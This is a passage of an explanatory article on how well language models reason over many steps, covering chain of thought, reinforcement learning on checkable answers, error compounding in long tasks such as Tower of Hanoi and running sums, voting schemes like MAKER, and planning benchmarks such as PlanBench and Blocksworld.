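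Models that wrote down the order after every move were right every time, on sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, the level of guessing. Models trained to work without written steps could follow only the beginning of a long sequence, about 8 moves with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight.

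Training also failed to find solutions that exist. He and colleagues included a puzzle that a transformer of fixed depth can in principle solve without writing out steps, however long the sequence. At 128 moves, the trained models got only a quarter of these right. In another experiment, models wrote down the order only once every several moves, and they did no better than guessing. Combining a few moves should have been possible, because the four-layer models had followed about 30 in a single pass without written steps.

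He and colleagues then posed the problem in words to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the model named the right final orientation in 62% of cases after four rotations and in 29% after eight. Beyond eight, it was right at most 7.5% of the time. Without the chain of thought, it was never right more than 3% of the time. The model needed to write out its steps, but it still usually failed when there were many, perhaps because small errors accumulate.

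### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Chain-of-thought prompting relies on the steps a model has learned to imitate from its training text. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and reliably. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program only has to compare the model's answer with the known one.

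GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how such training works. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and solution $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those in solutions with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to write an example solution or grade individual steps.

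OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made this kind of model widely known. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) says R1 was trained in several stages that combined large-scale reinforcement learning with supervised training on examples. DeepSeek also transferred R1's reasoning ability to smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which matched or beat leading general-purpose models such as GPT-4o on several mathematics and programming tests.

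The chains became much longer. A worked example in Wei and colleagues' prompt had a few short sentences, whereas researchers now let models use thousands of tokens on one competition problem. The reward in the example above does not depend on length. But a model that checks a result, or tries another method when it gets stuck, is right more often, so training can favour long chains indirectly.

Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that R1 has a "sweet spot" beyond which extra reasoning can lower its performance. They also found that it tends to return to ways of framing the problem that it has already explored, which keeps it from trying new ones. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern what extra steps make possible, because a model may use those steps badly.

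The content of the chain clearly matters. He and colleagues edited the chains of Qwen3-32B and three small versions of R1, and then made the models answer immediately. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting the chain. They also cut chains short on problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high school students. With the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the 2024 problems, and in 38% of them the answer already appeared in that half. So by the end of a chain, the model mostly repeats an answer it has already written.

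### What models can do without writing

To measure how much written reasoning helps a model, researchers have to stop the model from reasoning in writing. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons between written reasoning and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing had kept the models from reasoning in writing when they were supposed to answer directly. Even when Ariel and colleagues asked 29 models for only the final answer to GSM8K problems, the models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time, and most of these longer answers contained reasoning. Wei and colleagues' standard prompt probably avoided most of this problem because it included examples that gave only the answer. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, five such examples cut the share of long answers to 4%.

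To keep the model from reasoning before it answered, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens. Under this condition Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model of November 2026, scored 6.1 points lower on GSM8K than when it wrote out its steps. In 2022, the largest PaLM model had lost 39 points. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen4-Max lost 16 points. It appeared to lose only 2.7 points there when the researchers merely asked for a direct answer, because it still reasoned in most of its answers. This loss is harder to measure on the flagship models of three leading developers, because users can no longer switch off their reasoning.

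GSM8K is therefore no longer a useful test of whether the best models can reason in several steps, and none of these researchers argues that problems of two to eight steps resist automation. The small drop in accuracy when models do not write out their steps is harder to interpret, because the problems have been public since 2021 and a model may remember some of the answers.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found strong signs of such memory elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of well-known competition problems right without written steps, and it did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. Greenblatt then collected 907 mostly easy competition problems from less familiar sources, and on these accuracy fell as difficulty rose. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them without written steps and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens.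 OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released earlier in 2025, solved 20% without written steps.

One of the problems is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 gave the right answer (105) without written steps, although the prompt repeated the question five times. With such repeats, it solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a good high school competitor three to four minutes. Ng's rule of thumb in 2016 was that a task could probably be automated if a person could do it with less than one second of thought.

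Some of the clearest evidence on chain length comes from arithmetic expressions that Greenblatt generated at random, each with five to seven operations. Memorized answers help little with these problems, and the questions need no interpretation. Without writing out steps, GPT-3.5 solved 7% of them, GPT-4 about 10%, Opus 4.5 47% and Gemini 3 Pro 53%.

More layers probably explain little of this rise. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defined a measure of the longest computation a model can carry out without readable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) calculated a version of this measure for models whose parameters are public. The result mostly follows the number of layers and has grown only slowly in recent years. If the same is true of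 commercial models, the rise came mainly from training that makes better use of the layers they have.

Some newer models can also benefit from text that has no content, although Wei and colleagues' row of dots did not help LaMDA. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that filler tokens can replace a chain of thought on certain tasks, but noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 got no benefit from them on common tests. In Greenblatt's experiments, adding a string of numbers after the question raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, and repeating the question did the same. This fits the theory, since filler lets the network do more work in parallel but does not increase the number of steps it can take in sequence.

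On harder problems, models still depend heavily on what they write. When He and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with filler, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME problems. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by between 52 and 60 points for Qwen3-32B and the three small versions of R1. The largest model solved the most problems without its written reasoning, 33%, but its accuracy fell about as much as that of the smaller models.

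## Long sequences of simple steps

A model that writes out its steps can in principle carry out a calculation of any length. But it may get any step wrong, and later steps then build on the mistake. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, concluded that language models are bound to fail at long outputs. He titled a slide for a March 2023 debate "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it, as nearly all LLMs do.) If he is right, length alone can make a task resist automation, even when every step is easy and the model has all the knowledge it needs.

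### How errors compound

Suppose that a model gets each step right with the same probability $p$, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. It then gets two steps right with probability $p^2$, and $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. To find the horizon length at a 50% success rate, set this probability to one half and take logarithms:

$$p^{H} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-p}$$

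The approximation on the right is close when $p$ is near 1.

| Step accuracy | Horizon length at 50% success | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 90% |

LeCun's interpretation starts from the first row. A model that is right 99% of the time would do very well on most tests but would almost never complete a thousand steps without an error.

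Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew the opposite lesson from the same formula. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon ten times longer, so the same gain in accuracy adds more steps when the model is already more accurate. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point adds about 8 steps at 99% accuracy and nearly 350 at 99.8%. Both improvements would be hard to notice on a test of short questions, so progress could seem to slow while the length of the tasks a model can finish was growing fast.

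Which reading is right depends on how accurate models are and whether they meet the formula's assumptions of constant accuracy, independent errors and no correction.

### Long multiplication

Long multiplication was an early test case because each step is simple but the number of steps grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 one-digit products, and multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64, plus the carrying and adding. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 solved 59% of three-digit by three-digit problems and that its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers and, in a separate experiment, on problems with written working. In both cases, it became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed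 on larger ones.

The researchers also checked each intermediate number in the models' working. They separated errors made in a step from errors that came from carrying out a step correctly on numbers that were already wrong. The second kind was usually more common, so early mistakes did spread, as the compounding argument predicts. There were also signs that the models had memorized some answers. When GPT-3 got a four-digit by two-digit multiplication problem right, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time.

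Dziri and colleagues proved a version of the compounding argument that allows for recovery. Let $s_n$ be the probability that the result is correct after $n$ steps, and $\epsilon$ the probability of a mistake at each step. Let $c$ be the highest probability that a step returns to the correct value after an earlier mistake. Then

$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

and for long chains this upper bound approaches $c/(c+\epsilon)$. Dziri and colleagues assumed that $c$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, because a wrong number seldom leads to the right one by luck. Success then becomes very unlikely in a long chain. But $c$ can be large if the model checks its work. With a 1% error rate and a 50% chance of recovery at each later step, the bound levels off at 98%, however long the chain is. So the proof applies to a model that does not look for its mistakes.

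Models have become better at multiplication but still fail when the numbers are large enough. Most models tested in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) solved over 90% of three-digit problems without any written steps, but five-digit problems were too hard for even the best models without them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% up to eight digits, and every model failed at fifteen. Large numbers caused much less trouble in addition, where the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of digits instead of its square. This suggests that the number of steps matters, although some steps are harder than others. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5-2B did worse on problems of the same size when more columns required a carry.

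### A running sum

Multiplication tests do not show whether a model fails because it does not know the method or because it makes mistakes applying it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn of the conversation, the model receives one word and must look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the correct totals after these two words are 88 and 57.

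The researchers first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, that horizon corresponds to a step accuracy of at most 95.5%, well below the model's accuracy on the first step. The models had almost no trouble when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, but their accuracy dropped when they also had to keep a total from turn to turn.

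Accuracy therefore fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant $p$. One possible cause was the growing length of the conversation. Another was that the models' own mistakes, which stay in the conversation, made further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers and measuring accuracy at turn 100.

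Both causes were real. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, but very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy in all of these models, and more errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training on text prediction, since a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Larger models were no less prone to it. So errors are not independent either, and the simple formula is too optimistic for these models.

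The effect disappeared in models that reason before they answer. With their thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the chat software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Another experiment gives the second explanation some support. In it, models without a thinking mode stayed accurate longer when they were given only the most recent turns. Telling models to check their previous total helped less, because the check used up space and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

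Finally, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time in a single response:

| Model | Steps in one response |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without written steps | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so most of the difference between the first two rows comes from training the model to reason in writing. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900. The models may have made more errors than that and fixed some while reasoning. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and have successors, so 2,176 steps is not the current limit.

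A list of numbers can be added in any order, so in theory a network could do much of this work in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2 × 2 matrices, whose product depends on their order, and found the same pattern. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written steps, but when they wrote out the steps, models could multiply much longer chains.

How much self-conditioning matters in practical work is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three common tests and judged that something like it had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They admit that which step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

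### Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over Apple's study

The best-known test of long sequences uses a nineteenth-century puzzle. Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to bring the stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the $n-1$ smaller ones have to be out of the way, and afterwards they have to go back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

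$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Each added disk makes the solution much longer, but every move stays easy because a single rule determines it. The last column of the table below applies the compounding formula.

| Disks | Moves | Error rate that allows a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 in 45 |
| 8 | 255 | 1 in 368 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,476 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 in 1.5 million |

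In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely at four puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, once the puzzles were large enough. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size, and used a program to check every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. For Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks.

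Shojaee and colleagues thought accumulated slips could not fully explain the failures, for three reasons. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. And the models did far worse on River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to share a small boat without leaving any actor with a rival's agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11.

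Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote, objecting that the models had limited room for their answers. Writing each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 disks but not with 13. Lawsen also pointed out that the Apple study marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the tower with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were only a few trials.

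Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main result held, because the models already fail on much smaller puzzles. Writing out the moves for 8 disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed long before the token limit and suggested that they stop early to keep their answers short. One model did stop early, with the explanation "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early does not explain the wrong moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within the first 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. Random variation in the output was not the main cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 still failed at 8 disks with the randomness turned off. With it on, R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18% of attempts.

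A constant error rate also fits these figures poorly. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 1 in 40. At that rate a model would solve the five-disk tower less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever failed at it. The models must have made more mistakes per move on larger towers.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures on Tower of Hanoi to execution, in their interpretation, since the models follow the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake. Lawsen's programs support this interpretation, but they are weak evidence of reasoning because solutions to the puzzle are common in textbooks and online. River Crossing differs from Tower of Hanoi because the player has to find a plan. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large versions of River Crossing are also rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

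For automation, the programs matter more than the lists of moves. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to study reasoning, but anyone who needed the puzzle solved would let the model run its program, which makes no mistakes however long the sequence is. The same is true of multiplication and running sums. A long sequence of simple steps is an obstacle only when no program can carry them out, for example because each step requires reading a document and making a small judgement about it.

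### Checking every step by vote

Even then, a system can reduce errors by asking for each step several times. Suppose that a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and that the system takes three independent answers to each step and keeps the one that at least two of them agree on. The step can only go wrong if two or three of the answers are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

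This triples the work and raises the 50% horizon more than thirtyfold, from 69 steps to about 2,300.

This works only if the system votes on individual steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a complete solution of 1,000 steps is correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote among three complete solutions would almost never include a correct one.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Its system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. Only these and the strategy go into the next call, so the prompt stays short and earlier mistakes cannot influence the style of later answers.

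MAKER collects answers to each step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, then the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes at every step gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk tower without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises the chance to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes an error at a given step about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

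Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They threw away any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers of more than about 700 tokens, because the model's reasoning tended to become confused and circular. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only three votes, though one took 18 rounds.

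This is strong evidence against the view that a small error rate makes very long sequences impossible. But the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counts as a step, and each new call needs only the position of 20 disks. In many tasks, the progress so far can't be summarized so briefly. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues let models divide up the problem themselves, with promising results on long multiplication. They leave open whether there are important tasks that nobody can break into small enough steps.

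For voting to work, errors must also differ from one answer to the next. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely improved Gemma 3's results on the running sum. Their model still had the whole conversation in its context, so its answers may have shared mistakes.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

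Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red pieces and $n$ blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty space between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding forward or jumping over a single piece of the other colour, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. With 13 pieces on each side, this takes 195 moves, far fewer than the million for the 20-disk tower. As before, the prompt contained the best strategy, and the models could not use tools.

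When OpenAI's o4-mini worked on one move of Tower of Hanoi at a time, it rarely made an error at any step. On Checkers Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong in more than half of its attempts. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 pieces on each side. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts makes an error on such a move more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and more votes lower this further. One hard step is enough to ruin the solution, because each call receives only the current position and later calls can't detect the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

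Different models mostly had trouble with different steps, which suggests that these positions are not inherently hard. Combining several models might therefore avoid many of the failures, but Pushkin and Abbé tried another remedy. Their method, LEAD, first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model plays out eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and LEAD uses these sequences to vote on the next move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to detect the mistake.

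With voting but no lookahead, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side but only 16% of those with 12. With lookahead, it solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. Lookahead made o4-mini slightly worse on easy moves but better on hard ones. After making a correct move, GPT-5.2 became very reliable for several moves. This is a helpful form of self-conditioning, so hiding all of the history from a model, as MAKER does, has a drawback as well as a benefit.

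The horizon in this puzzle therefore depended on the few worst steps, and average accuracy is a poor measure of them. A model with 99% accuracy could fail at random once in a hundred steps, or it could fail at the same step every time. Voting helps in the first case, but the second requires a different model, more context or an outside check.

### A proposed limit on unbroken chains

Some researchers still argue that length itself sets a limit. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, claims that a model loses its hold on the right answer if it reasons for long enough in a single unbroken chain, even when there are no alternatives to choose between. Liao measures this hold by the "decision advantage" $\rho$, which is 1 when the model's internal state separates the right conclusion from the wrong one perfectly and 0 when it does no better than chance. The theorem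 states that after $L$ steps

$$\rho(L) \le \rho_0\, e^{-\gamma L}, \qquad L^* = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{\rho_0}{\tau}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the advantage at the start, $\gamma$ the rate of decay and $\tau$ the lowest advantage at which the reasoning is still reliable. Beyond the critical length $L^*$ it is not.

The result follows from Liao's single assumption that every step makes the states belonging to a right and a wrong conclusion harder to tell apart, by at least a fixed factor $\eta$ below 1. Liao sets $\gamma = -\ln \eta$. In an appendix, Liao acknowledges that nobody has derived this assumption from the way transformers work.

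Even if it holds, the limit can be very distant. If a model copies a yes-or-no fact from each step to the next and gets it wrong once in 10,000 times, $\eta$ for this simple process is 0.9998, and the advantage takes about 11,500 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. The theorem gives no particular length without a measured value of $\eta$, much as $p^t$ gives none without a value of $p$.

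The assumption may also not hold for a transformer, because the model can reread the question at every step and Liao's definition of its state includes the text so far. If the question has one correct answer, a state that contains the question has enough information to determine that answer, however many steps have gone by. The model may fail to use this information, but that is an execution error, and the theorem is about lost information.

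The theorem also assumes no backtracking, fresh starts or outside help. Reasoning models often backtrack within a chain, and MAKER starts fresh at every step. Liao accepts that long reasoning is possible if a system divides it into shorter segments, so the claim is narrower than LeCun's.

Liao's experiments add little support. In one simulation, an agent walks along a line while random noise sometimes turns it back, so its failures on long lines result from noise that Liao added. In another experiment, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o explored the rooms of a text-based game and reached more of them when the system regularly started a new segment and blocked repeated moves. But the system stored the model's answer for each room and set of available actions, and reused it whenever that combination recurred. An agent that returned to a room would then get the same instruction, which could send it in circles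 even if no information was lost over time.

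## Planning puzzles

A planning problem specifies only the starting situation, the possible actions and the goal. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, whereas in a running sum or a long multiplication the method determines every step. Most sequences of actions fail, so a solver can apply all the rules correctly and still not find a plan.

### Blocksworld

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. A state is the list of facts that hold at one moment, such as which block is on which and whether the hand is empty. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. To stack block X on block Y, the hand must be holding X and Y must be clear, meaning that nothing is on it. Afterwards X is on Y, Y is no longer clear and the hand is empty. The other actions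 are putting a block down on the table, picking one up from the table and unstacking one from another block.

A program can check any proposed plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes one that tests each action's preconditions against the current state, then tests whether the goal holds at the end.

Suppose that block C stands on block A, that block B stands alone on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half of the goal but leaves A at the bottom of the pile, so the hand has to take B off again to reach it. Starting with the other half, by moving C to the table and putting A on B, also fails because B cannot go onto C with A on top of it. The shortest plan puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, which takes six actions. A plan that starts by putting B on C takes at least ten.

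Planning means choosing those six actions, as opposed to executing them. The choice gets harder quickly as blocks are added, since three blocks can form 13 arrangements and ten can form about 59 million. In Blocksworld, a solver can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This method always works and takes at most four actions per block, so search is needed only to find the shortest plan. Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse but cannot pull them, has no such method, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

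### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known sceptic about planning by language models. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that an LLM retrieves something close to the plans in its training text instead of working one out. They doubted that it could be reasoning in any principled way, because it takes about the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. This argument is weaker for models that write out their steps, because they can use more tokens on harder problems.

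Kambhampati and colleagues distinguished knowing which actions exist from assembling them into a sequence that works. LLMs are good at the first, so a model's plan for a wedding looks convincing. People rarely follow such a plan exactly as written, so they may not notice when one step undoes another. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that LLMs cannot reliably check plans either. In their graph-colouring tests, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own solutions, because it rejected some correct ones.

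Much of the evidence comes from PlanBench, a set of tests that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, built from problems like those in planning competitions. It covers eight abilities, including writing a plan, checking one and repairing one after a surprise. Its best-known part consists of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans take 2 to 16 actions. The prompt states all the rules, and a program checks the model's answer. This is how many of the 600 problems various systems solved without a worked example in the prompt:

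| System | Plain Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (a classical planner) | 600 | 600 |

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 39 of 50 people found a valid plan when given one problem each. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 further problems with solutions raised its score only to about 20%.

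Difficulty with search does not fully explain these scores. When given a sequence of actions, GPT-4 correctly stated the resulting state only 31.8% of the time, although this task requires no search.

### What the disguise tests

Mystery Blocksworld renames the actions and properties in Blocksworld problems. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block on the table has the property "planet". The rules, the number of possible states and the length of every solution stay the same, and a classical planner performs equally well on both versions. The models' scores therefore fall because the new words don't connect to what the models learned about blocks and hands, not because the problems need longer reasoning or a larger search.

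GPT-4 solved none of the 600 problems when random strings replaced misleading words such as "attack", so the misleading meanings alone don't explain its failures. It also solved only 10% of the Mystery problems when the prompt explained how to translate them back into ordinary Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns. The 2017 criterion ruled out long reasoning that depends on background knowledge because machines lacked that knowledge, whereas the models of 2023 had it and could hardly plan when they couldn't use it.

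### What reasoning models changed

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's o1, within a week of its release in September 2024. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings. On 110 plain problems that require 20 to 40 actions, its score fell to 23.6%, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions.

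Given 100 problems with impossible goals, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and wrote out a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. With random strings, it recognised only 16 and declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved each of the original problems in a fraction of a second on a personal computer.

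Later models closed most of this gap. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, elevator control and the coordination of planetary rovers. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. They included LAMA, a common standard of comparison, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers have since added models from 2026:

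| Solver | Plain problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when random strings replaced the original names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped there. But its score fell by seven problems in those four domains and by seven in the four it never recognised, so retrieval of familiar plans is a poor explanation for this result.

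The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best planner solved 31. On the rover problems, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34.

### Length or search

Some failures clearly come from length. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro much larger Blocksworld problems. In one series, the model had to dig a single block out of one of 12 ever taller towers. In another, the number of towers, their height and the number of blocks to retrieve all grew together. These are its results by the length of the shortest plan:

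| Shortest plan | One block to retrieve | Several blocks to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 280 actions | 8 of 8 | 14 of 14 |
| 281–620 actions | 5 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| More than 620 actions | 0 of 32 | 0 of 15 |

Neither series requires much search. The researchers placed the blocks so that retrieving one never gets in the way of another, and clearing whatever lies on top always works. In its successful plans, the model used about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of plan length. This suggests that it followed a fixed procedure, because a search would normally need disproportionately more work on larger problems.

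The failures seem to have been caused by the length of the plans rather than the length of the descriptions, although longer plans also came with longer descriptions. The largest problem the model solved had about 3,700 blocks in the first series and about 1,600 in the second, but the longest successful plans were of similar length (619 and 536 actions). This limit is not firm, because the model solved a few problems with plans of about 1,000 actions or more when Bohnet and colleagues restated them as changes to a graph.

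In another experiment, each tower held two of the blocks the model had to retrieve, and the goal forced it to alternate between towers. It found valid plans for 18 of 50 problems, about the same share as in a similar series without this complication (14 of 43). But only 5 of the 18 valid plans were as short as possible, compared with 9 of the 14. Interference between goals made plans longer than necessary more often than it made them invalid.

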